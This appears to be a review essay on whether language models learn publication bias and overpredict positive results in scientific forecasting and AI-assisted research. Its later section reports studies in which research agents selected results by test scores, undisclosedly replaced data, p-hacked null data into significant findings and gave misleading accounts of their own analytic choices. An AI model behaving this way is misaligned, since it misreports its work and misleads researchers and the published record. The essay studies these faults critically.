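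The model probably hadn't memorised the answers, because it was no less accurate on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. Publication bias could still be responsible, because a model could learn from published experiments that effects are usually large and apply that pattern to an experiment it has never seen. But this explanation would require the literature to be badly inflated. For the older antidepressants, multiplying the effects in journal articles by 0.76 is enough to bring them down to those in the FDA's files.

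Another explanation is that simulated people vary too little. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The effect size is 0.2, and a study with 100 people in each group would usually miss it. Now suppose a model correctly predicts the 0.3-point shift but underestimates how much people differ, so its simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The effect size becomes 0.6, and the same study would almost always detect it.

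Such an error might explain some results from Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat dozens of published psychology experiments with simulated participants. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, often with larger effect sizes than in the original studies. It also produced significant results where the originals had found none. However, simulated participants who all answer alike would produce the same pattern, and in some cases the original study may have been too small to detect a real effect.

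Too little variation can't be the whole explanation if the raw difference between the groups' averages is also too large. A model might, for example, overreact to whatever differs between two prompts, when a real participant would skim the text and forget half of it. Adding realistic variation would correct the effect sizes if too little variation were the only problem, but it wouldn't reduce an exaggerated difference between the averages.

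Hoq and Weninger's own experiment shows how much the errors depend on the model. They had data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label. Three models then rated the headlines in the role of each participant. Among the real people, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2, but 16.8% for a small Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. Llama's ratings also did not depend on whether a headline suited the participant's politics, which removed one ordinary source of variation. All three models had presumably learned from text with much the same publication bias, yet two of them slightly understated the effect. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that publication bias is a poor explanation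 for Llama's error.

### Direct forecasts of effect sizes

If models exaggerate effects because they are simulating participants, they should exaggerate less when they forecast effects directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models had no web access, and the results came out after each model's stated knowledge cut-off. For each outcome, each model gave an expected effect and a range meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time.

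GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting zero. Doubling every true effect would also give a mean squared error of 0.040, because each error would be the same size as when predicting zero, but in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra therefore can't have overstated every effect by that much.

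Vivalt also plotted forecasts against results. The lines of best fit for the three newest models had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90. If those lines predict results from forecasts, the forecasts need to shrink by only 10% to 14%, compared with 44% for GPT-4's simulated effects. If they predict forecasts from results, the slopes are less informative, because sampling error in the results would push them below one even for a perfect forecaster. The 80% ranges were about right for five of the models, containing between 75% and 83% of the results, but those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model by knowledge cut-off, contained only 65%.

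These forecasts are much better than a severe inherited bias would allow, but Vivalt could score them only against results that researchers had released. The sample would not include a trial that its investigators abandoned after a null result. A model could therefore do well by predicting published effects without correcting for the missing ones. Vivalt notes that relying on randomised trials may reduce selective reporting, but trials that nobody wrote up would still be missing. Hewitt and colleagues' archive is a stricter test in this respect because it includes unpublished experiments.

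The two studies also differ in their models, subject matter and method of prediction, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to asking directly. Running both methods with the same model on the same experiments would show how much of the exaggeration comes from the simulation.

### Cancer trials

Language models sometimes underestimate the chance of success. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage (Phase 3) cancer trials would run to completion. Of these trials, 75.4% did. The average forecast was 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 69.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. A general bias toward predicting success should have pushed these averages above the true rate.

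However, completing a trial doesn't show that the drug works. Companies complete many trials of drugs that turn out not to work, and they stop others because they run short of patients or money. Of the 434 trials that stopped early in Fezzi's wider collection of 2,366, only 68 listed lack of benefit as the reason. A model could therefore underestimate how often trials are completed and still greatly overestimate how often the drugs work.

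Many of the forecasts also came from memory. Given a trial's design without its title or registry number, the models supplied the exact eight-digit number for between 43% and 69% of the trials. They also recalled many outcomes, with errors that leaned towards failure. Among the trials that a model recalled as having stopped early, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had in fact been completed. Such false memories could lower a model's average forecast regardless of its general estimate of how often trials succeed.

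Fezzi included only trials with posted results, which might have raised the completion rate above that of trials in general. Her other data show little sign of this. Of 243 trials that reached a final status from December 2025 onwards, whether or not they had posted results, 192 (79%) had completed.

The models may have shown no optimism here because they were familiar with registry numbers, though this is only a guess. The registry also lists trials that stop, so a model that learned about cancer trials from it learned from a less filtered source than the journals.

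Fezzi also tested the models on 136 trials that reached a final status after GPT-5.5's training cut-off, though some of these could have been in the training data of models with later cut-offs. Given one completed and one stopped trial, Claude gave the completed one the higher probability 72% of the time, and the other models did so between 57% and 65% of the time. With the same information, the range on the main set was 72% to 90%. The newer trials may have been harder to predict, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But the averages from the main set are weak evidence of what these models would expect of a trial they had never encountered.

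### A test in which half the hypotheses are true

In a study of cell biology and genetics, models also underestimated the probability of success. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 problems for training models and several thousand more for testing them. Each problem states a hypothesis, for instance that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The answer comes from an experiment that the model hasn't seen.

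Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, so their overall scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always said 50%.

Answering 50% every time is an unusually good strategy in this test because Igoe and colleagues balanced it so that half of the hypotheses are true. In real experiments, most genes don't respond strongly to most drugs. Suppose one such hypothesis in ten is true, and the evidence is four times as likely to appear when a hypothesis is true as when it is false. The correct probability is then 31%, but the same evidence justifies 80% in a test where half the hypotheses are true. A model calibrated to real experiments would answer 31% and look far too sceptical in this test.

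Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, which only modestly improved the match between probabilities and outcomes and made the models worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Unrealistic test proportions may therefore not explain all of the error, although the models may also have failed to apply the instruction. Further training on the balanced problems worked much better. It taught an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give probabilities of about the right size. Most of that improvement carried over to a type of biology missing from its training, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. The training therefore mainly transferred how high the probabilities should be, which depends on the proportion of true hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues had chosen.

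The models' probabilities moved in the right direction on average in response to the evidence, and usually too far. The low averages therefore don't come from a general tendency to discount good results. They are evidence against the idea that models treat any scientific hypothesis as probably true, but they don't show that the models' probabilities for biological hypotheses are too low.

Stated probabilities can also be poor for reasons unrelated to positive results. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, about as often as human experts, but their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they judged hard to predict without running the experiment to about 80%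 on those they judged easiest. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The newer models Vivalt tested, however, tended to give wider ranges where their errors were larger.

### Predicting that nothing will happen

In the studies described so far, researchers chose what the models should forecast. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, let models choose their own hypotheses. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, some background and the authors' hypotheses. Of the authors surveyed, 98.6% confirmed the extracted hypotheses. A filter then discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing a hypothesis. 26 models read the remaining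 puzzles and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

Bao and colleagues counted how often these were null hypotheses in a strict sense, where the researcher expects to find no effect. They didn't count the routine null hypotheses that statistical tests are designed to reject. In one paper, for example, the researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility to the other party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing views would reduce the hostility, and OpenAI's o3 predicted that they would reduce it in some people and increase it in others.

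Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of the papers. Every model did so less often, and nearly all of them did so in fewer than 0.4%. Giving the models the paper's introduction or web search didn't close the gap. The gap also appeared in 10,000 puzzles from 2026 journal articles that had no preprint and that the models had probably never seen. Human authors had predicted a null in about 1% of these, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

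The models proposed nulls somewhat more often where the authors had, but in 90.6% of those cases none of the 26 models proposed one. Where at least one model proposed a null, the authors had done so only about 4% of the time. Models and authors therefore disagree about where a null is plausible as well as about how often to suggest one.

The human figure is an imperfect standard. Authors wrote these preprints after seeing their results, and some may have presented a disappointing finding as what they had expected. That would raise the human rate, while not writing up null results would lower it. Authors also know about pilot data that their introductions don't mention. The gap is large in relative terms but amounts to less than one percentage point.

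A model can propose a hypothesis without assigning it a high probability. Suppose a model correctly estimates that authors would predict a null for 1% of puzzles of a given kind. If it always proposes the most likely hypothesis, it will never propose a null for those puzzles. It could also give an idea only a 20% chance of working and suggest it anyway because the result would be interesting. Bao and colleagues have good evidence that models seldom suggest studies expected to find no effect, but this doesn't tell us what success rate the models expect.

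### Judges that seldom reject an idea

Models' ratings of ideas are closer to a measure of what the models expect. Bao and colleagues emailed the preprints' authors and asked each to rate five of the models' hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that they thought probable and ones that resembled their own work. Probability counted more than twice as much as novelty or feasibility. More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, even when they rated the hypotheses just as highly.

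Three models then rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, but the models rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the nine-point scale. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any measure. The models came closest to the experts when rating how likely a hypothesis was to be true. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread of their ratings. Two of the models also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

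This is better evidence of optimism than the missing null hypotheses, because the models were rating the ideas' chances. But a model could give every idea a six for reasons other than having learned from journals that most ideas succeed. It may have learned in post-training to be encouraging, or it may be unable to tell good ideas from bad ones and so avoid the ends of the scale. The scientists also knew that a model had written the hypotheses, which may have lowered the marks they gave.

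Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. In biology, it then agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was more probable 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best existing scoring models they tested were close to chance. A model of this size could evidently judge better once it had expert ratings to learn from. The poor judgements of ordinary assistants may therefore be due less to what they learned in pretraining than to how later training taught them to answer.

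Bao and colleagues also looked for signs that models are changing the literature. In nearly 39 million papers on medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, the share whose abstracts contained no statement of a null effect had been falling. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that share rose again, especially in medicine. The timing doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the data don't include which authors used a model or what for. AI polishing probably didn't cause it, since 100,000 older abstracts kept the same rate of null statements after Claude Opus 5.5 polished them. If models steer researchers away from null results, later models will learn from a more heavily filtered record.

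Exaggeration in summaries is a separate fault. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that models often overgeneralise limited findings, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients everywhere. A model can do this to an accurate study, including one with a null result. The error comes from how the model summarises the paper in front of it, so a complete scientific record would not prevent it.

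### Training text or post-training?

Bao and colleagues suggest that the shortage of null hypotheses comes partly from publication bias in the training text. But the authors' own rate of about 1% already reflects their habit of predicting effects. A model that copied this habit would also propose a null about 1% of the time, so something else must lower the model's rate. The model may learn rare patterns poorly in pretraining, it may favour the most likely answer when it writes, or post-training may discourage negative answers.

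Bao and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses than its base model, and the post-trained Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, but the post-trained OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern.

That is fair as a general statement, but null hypotheses became much rarer after post-training in two models and only slightly more common in the third, so post-training could still be a cause. The models in the main comparison proposed at most 35 null hypotheses in 10,000 puzzles, and if OLMo's rate was similar, a 3% increase is about one extra hypothesis. Probably some methods of post-training strongly suppress null hypotheses and others don't. Since companies train their assistants in different ways, a result for one assistant may not hold for another. Three small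 models are too few to show which methods are responsible.

The comparison doesn't show that the base models were free of bias, either. A base model could propose nulls as often as human authors do and still overestimate how often experiments succeed, because it could have learned both habits from the same papers. To find out, researchers would need to have base models forecast unfiltered results. None of the forecasting tests above used a base model, unless some of the open models that Hewitt and colleagues tried were base models.

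### Does the error grow with publication bias?

If models overpredict positive results because they learned from the published literature, they should do so most in the fields with the most publication bias. Lee proposes checking this across areas of medicine. For each area, researchers would compare the share of published trials that are positive with the true success rate from trial registries. They would then see whether models' errors are larger in areas where the gap is wider. Lee would take a positive correlation as evidence that publication bias directly causes the errors.

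As it stands, the test could give a positive result for a model that has learned nothing from journals. Suppose that in three areas 90% of published trials are positive, while the true success rates are 30%, 50% and 70%. A model that knows nothing about these areas predicts 50% for each.

| Area | Published success rate | True success rate | Publication gap | Forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
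| A | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 50% | 20 points too high |
| B | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 50% | None |
| C | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 50% | 20 points too low |

The gap and the error are perfectly correlated, because researchers calculate both by subtracting the true success rate. To avoid this, they would have to compare areas where trials succeed about equally often but journals publish failures at different rates. Even then, the areas might differ in how much text exists about them or how hard their trial results are to predict.

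Lee also proposes two simpler experiments. One would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask how likely each was to succeed. Lee expects models to give the failed trials systematically high probabilities. But if 40% of trials succeed and nothing distinguishes them in advance, the right forecast is 40% for every trial, including the failures. A fairer test is whether the average forecast across all the trials exceeds their actual success rate. Fezzi made that comparison using the same registry, but for completion rather than success. Fezzi's trials were all for cancer and Vivalt's sample was all economics, so neither study can show whether models do worse in fields with more publication bias.

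The other experiment would add records of related trials to the prompt: only successes, only failures, both, or both with an explanation of the failures. Lee predicts that showing only successes will make the forecasts worse. That would be useful to anyone who gives a model search results from journals, but it wouldn't show where the model's original expectations came from, because the added records change only the prompt, not the training.

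The most direct test would be to train two small models from scratch on reports of the same experiments, but with most of the null results removed from one model's training data. Both models would then predict the results of new experiments in the same field. If the model trained on the filtered reports predicted more positive results, the missing reports would be the cause, because the two models would be otherwise identical.

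## What do AI research assistants miss when failed experiments go unpublished?

An AI research assistant is a language model that scientists use to find papers, choose experiments, write and run code, or analyse data. If it learned mainly from reports of success, it could give poor advice about what to try next. This is convenient to check in machine learning, where an experiment is usually just a program. Researchers can run ideas that nobody would have published and compare the results with a model's forecasts.

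### What machine learning papers leave out

Failures are also scarce in published machine learning research. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared a machine learning method with a standard method for solving the equations of fluid flow. In 76 of them (93%), the researchers claimed that the new method outperformed the standard one. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 claims (79%) rested on a weak baseline, meaning that the comparison was unfair to the standard method.

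Solving such equations on a computer involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose a neural network gives a rough answer in one second, while a standard solver takes a hundred seconds to give a very precise one. Comparing those times makes the network look a hundred times faster, even though the solver might need only half a second to give an equally rough answer. A fair comparison therefore uses an efficient standard method and holds either accuracy or running time equal.

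Only 16 of the 82 articles claimed that their method beat a strong baseline. Beating a weak baseline gives readers little reason to think a new method is better, although it doesn't prove the method is worse. Like the switched outcomes in the antidepressant trials, a weak baseline lets a disappointing method enter the literature as a success. The review can't show how many other methods failed and went unreported.

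Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, blame the shortage of published negative results on how the field judges papers. Reviewers rate a new method mainly by its predictive performance on selected problems, so a method that doesn't beat competing ones is hard to publish, however carefully researchers tested it. Karl and colleagues argue that this makes the field inefficient and gives researchers the wrong incentives. Their position paper doesn't measure how many results are missing. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a method may fail due to a bad idea, the wrong settings or a bug in the code.

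Many failed experiments are too small for a paper. A developer might try thirty changes to a training program in a week, keep two and delete the rest. They wouldn't write an article about the other 28, even for a journal that welcomed negative results.

### Forecasting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two methods compared in a conference paper had won on more benchmarks (standard tests). Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea newer than GPT-4.1's training data. GPT-4.1, with access to older papers, was right 51.9% of the time, and other leading models at the time did little better. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%.

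Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers disagreed. Under this strict scoring, a model that guessed at random both times would have scored 25%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some useful judgement that it applied inconsistently, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the 6,000 examples were not enough by themselves.

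Every pair in this test came from a published paper, where an idea that failed outright would rarely appear. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new way of prompting language models with a baseline. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Someone who guessed but gave consistent answers would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The system scored similarly (64.4%) on 45 published pairs about language processing, where panels of five experts scored 48.9%. It showed no sign of doing worse on unpublished ideas, but both samples are small.

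The type of text the model consulted also mattered. On 600 of the test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any papers, 38.8% with the abstracts of relevant papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Wen and colleagues found that the abstracts biased the model towards older ideas. They also point out that abstracts omit details such as ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see whether each one helps. Ablation studies are one of the few places where a successful paper reports what made no difference, so an assistant that reads only abstracts misses even published failures.

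### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran all the ideas themselves, so publication could not filter the results. They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictor from a given dataset, and started each one from a solution near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to the code and carried them out. Five models then read the code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 of the 288 ideas. To pool the tasks, the researchers expressed each score change in standard deviations of the score changes on the same task.

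Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in its predictions that the results account for, was 0.49, and it got the direction right for 82% of the ideas. The figures for Kimi K3, the weakest model, were 0.13 and 69%. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R-squared of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one of the dog-breed experiments, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights and predicted that it would make the results worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

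An R-squared of 0.49 is still useful for choosing experiments. If predictions and results follow normal distributions, picking the idea with the highest predicted result achieves on average √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from picking the idea that turns out best, with both gains measured from the average idea. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and the result of a training run depends partly on chance.

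They report that all five models underestimated large changes, both improvements and losses. For Opus 5.5, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.61, so when the actual rise was 2 standard deviations, the predicted rise averaged about 1.2. However, because this line gives the average prediction for each result, chance variation in the results would pull its slope below 1 even for a perfect forecaster, as it may have done for Vivalt's forecasters. If chance caused half of the variation in results, a perfect forecaster's slope would be 0.5.

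Someone choosing between ideas needs the opposite line, which gives the average result for each prediction. Its slope is R-squared divided by the reported slope, which is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models. So if Opus 5.5 forecasts a score 1 standard deviation higher for one idea than for another, the real difference will average about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, the models' forecasts are too spread out for their accuracy, and a user should shrink the differences between them. GPT-4's simulated survey effects needed a larger correction of the same kind.

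Each model's line passed close to zero, so when an idea changed nothing, the model on average predicted roughly no change. The errors therefore don't amount to general optimism. Relative to the other models, each model's forecasts for its own ideas were higher by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

However, the test doesn't mirror ordinary research, because Bansal and colleagues wanted half of the ideas to make the score worse and had the proposers disguise these as sensible suggestions. Forecasters that took the suggestions at face value could be misled. But Bansal and colleagues also told the forecasters that changes sometimes do harm or nothing, and asked them to predict honestly, "negative outcomes included". A user who just asks whether an idea is worth trying doesn't give that warning.

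The average error also depends on the mix of good and bad ideas. Suppose the typical idea in a real project lowers the score by 0.5 standard deviations. If Opus 5.5 predicted changes there as it did in this test, it would forecast an average fall of about 0.3, which is too optimistic by 0.2. In a project where most ideas helped, the same tendency would make it too pessimistic. Ideas that were meant to help did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 proposed them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3, so the right level of optimism depends a lot on which model proposes the ideas. The competitions are also public, so the models may have read accounts of what worked in them, which they couldn't do for a new research problem.

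### Adding the missing records

If assistants lack information about failed experiments, one remedy is to put complete laboratory records in the prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this with 2,653 records of their own experiments, which used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Each record describes the starting system, the exact change to it and the measured result, including results worse than the starting point.

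Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it hadn't seen, first without records and then with records from the same project. Wang and colleagues measured how well its ranking of the changes correlated with the true ranking.

| Project | Records supplied | Changes to predict | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
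| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Training a model on mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Two simple statistical methods that used the same records without a language model averaged about 0.56 and 0.60. The records and the model's general knowledge were therefore much more useful together than alone.

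Extra reasoning helped far less than adding records. In the first project, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest moved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 models on this project, and the weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the best without them (0.62). This is good evidence that the models lacked relevant information, since neither a better model nor more reasoning could replace it.

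Records from other projects also helped, but less. Across five projects that pretrained small language models, 244 records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. In one case, a history of successes led to a wrong prediction. The researchers tried a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights, on a system that already used Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a method that copied the results of the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement. The change made performance worse, by almost exactly the amount Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

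The experiments don't show that the failures in the records caused the gain. Wang and colleagues varied the model, the reasoning effort and the project that the records came from, but no test in the paper or its appendices removed the failed runs while keeping the successful ones. Successful runs alone might have produced much of the gain, because they also show which kinds of change matter in a particular system and how much. To isolate the effect of the failures, researchers could compare how a model performs with two sets of records of equal size, one containing only improvements and the other a random sample of everything tried.

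In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine learning tasks. Most of these programs failed, with 52% crashing and 7% running out of time. The model predicts what a program will print when it runs, including any error message. Its prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for a much larger model without this training. On three tasks absent from its training, the figures were 53.3% and 42.1%, so much of the advantage came from familiarity with the tasks.

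Ko and colleagues write that they kept the failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs. That is plausible, but they didn't compare their model with a version trained without the failures. A crash is also a different kind of failure from a null result. A careful reader could often find the cause of a crash in the code, such as a misspelled name. A program that runs perfectly but is no better than the old one contains no such mistake, and this is the kind of failure that publication bias removes.

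Chemistry offers a more direct test of whether failures are useful. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, trained a model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They used reinforcement learning, which can penalise wrong predictions as well as reward right ones, so the model could also learn from failed reactions. With as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many unsuccessful ones, it performed as well as or better than the best existing methods. This shows that failures can contain usable information, but the benefit appeared where successful examples were scarce, which they aren't for a chemist's assistant trained on millions of successful reactions. The model was also specialised and trained on structured data, so the result doesn't show how much a general assistant would gain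 from descriptions of failed experiments.

### How an assistant creates its own file drawer

AI research assistants can also make reports of failed experiments scarcer. They already propose fewer null hypotheses than human authors do, and once they run experiments, they can discard disappointing results much faster than a person could.

Machine learning researchers divide their data into three parts to avoid overestimating a model's accuracy. They train the model on the first part, use the second (validation) to choose between versions, and keep the third (test) for a single final measurement. If they choose a version because of its test result, that result will probably be too high. Suppose an agent builds 20 versions that are all truly 80% accurate and measures each on a separate sample of 1,000 examples. Chance will typically shift each measurement by about 1.3 percentage points, and the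 highest of the 20 will average about 82.4%. This is the winner's curse, the overestimation that results from picking an estimate because it is large. A paper that reports only the best version exaggerates the method's accuracy, even though it contains no false numbers, and leaves 19 results unreported.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took five candidate experiments from a project, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that properly chose by training and validation results would keep choosing the same candidate. Luo and colleagues report that both systems favoured strong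 test results, even when the training or validation results were weak.

Both systems also sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated, without disclosing this in the finished paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported a test accuracy of 71% on a task where deliberate errors in the labels should have limited it to about 70%. The AI Scientist v2 also favored easy benchmarks when it could see the best previous score on each, which could weaken its evidence in a different way. With those scores visible, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% without them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

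Selective reporting persists in much newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich invented a 2,000-person trial of an employment programme in which every effect of the programme was exactly zero. They gave the data to coding agents and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding", letting them choose the outcome, the group of participants and the details of the analysis. A test fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. GPT-6-Luna had the highest rate, with 97 out of 99.

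Nine outcomes were each measured at 6 and 12 months, which gives the agent 18 possible tests before it looks at any subgroup. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one being significant by chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. Looking through the list of outcomes is therefore enough to explain Opus 5.5's rate, while Luna's suggests a much wider search across subgroups and forms of analysis.

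Only about five of Rosenthal's hundred laboratories got a significant result by chance. If a hundred researchers gave data like these to Luna and published what it reported, about 98 would have a significant result. The findings would concern different outcomes and groups, so they might not support each other, but few of the papers would contain a null result.

The request for a compelling finding put some pressure on the agents to search for one. But the prompt also asked them to discuss the exploratory nature of the result, and many researchers make similar requests. Gunsilius and colleagues found a similar result with real data. They took data from three published economics studies and assigned an imaginary or reshuffled treatment that could have had no effect. Luna reported a significant result for 97% of these datasets. Selection depends on the agent and the task, however. On data from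 a well-known study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis whether or not the result looked favourable.

An agent's own account of its choices is not a reliable check on them. In another test, Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. After running the first of six regressions, it described the other five as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. The agents also tried to correct for having run several tests, but this didn't restore the proper error rate because the results had influenced which tests they counted.

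Agents do have one advantage over human researchers here, which is that someone can run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly a result influenced the choice of analysis. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's original analysis on each, which divides the samples into those where it looks at least as significant as before and those where it doesn't. Then they start a fresh agent on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If a is the rate on the favourable samples, b the rate on the others and p the reported p-value, the corrected p-value is

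pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a and b are equal, the result did not affect the choice of analysis and p stays the same. In the immigration example, fresh agents chose the original analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others. The correction therefore raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant. In the employment trial, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

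The method requires hundreds of extra runs for each finding and misses real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the programme a real effect on employment, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected results were significant only 49% of the time. The correction assumes that people did not revise the prompt after seeing the results, and it works poorly for analyses that agents seldom repeat. Choosing the analysis beforehand requires fewer runs and loses less information, but it rules out the open-ended search that many people use agents for.

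The agent's discarded analyses can also remain in its logs, whereas a human researcher may keep no record of an abandoned regression. Luo and colleagues used a language model to detect faults in automated research projects. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. Publishing these files would therefore make some unreported results available, but an assistant later trained only on the papers would still miss them.

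### Does each step multiply the bias?

Chauhan argues that the steps of automated research compound one another's bias. One example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, which received little support in a large replication project. An assistant asked for ways to improve self-control might retrieve the many earlier positive studies and write a persuasive proposal. An automated reviewer might then approve the proposal for its novelty and citations. This could happen without the assistant inventing any facts if the failed replication is missing from what it reads.

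Chauhan tries to measure the total effect with an "amplification index". The paper assigns 1.4 to retrieving papers, 1.3 to writing about them and 1.2 to automated review, then multiplies these numbers to conclude that a standard system can amplify the distortion 2.18 times. Chauhan acknowledges that the three numbers are rough estimates, not measurements of a working system.

Most of the evidence behind these numbers doesn't measure how much assistants favour positive results. The retrieval number draws partly on the TESS archive, where strong results were more likely to be published. But that filter acts before an assistant searches, and the null result gap is already meant to capture it, so the calculation risks counting the same bias twice. The writing number comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's study of overgeneralised summaries, which are a separate fault from favouring positive results.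 The review number comes from evidence that language models prefer longer answers and answers in certain positions.

Chauhan also tries lower values and finds that amplification remains. This result is nearly guaranteed because the index requires each number to be at least 1. The index therefore can't represent a system that searches for failed replications and gives them extra weight, which would need a number below 1.

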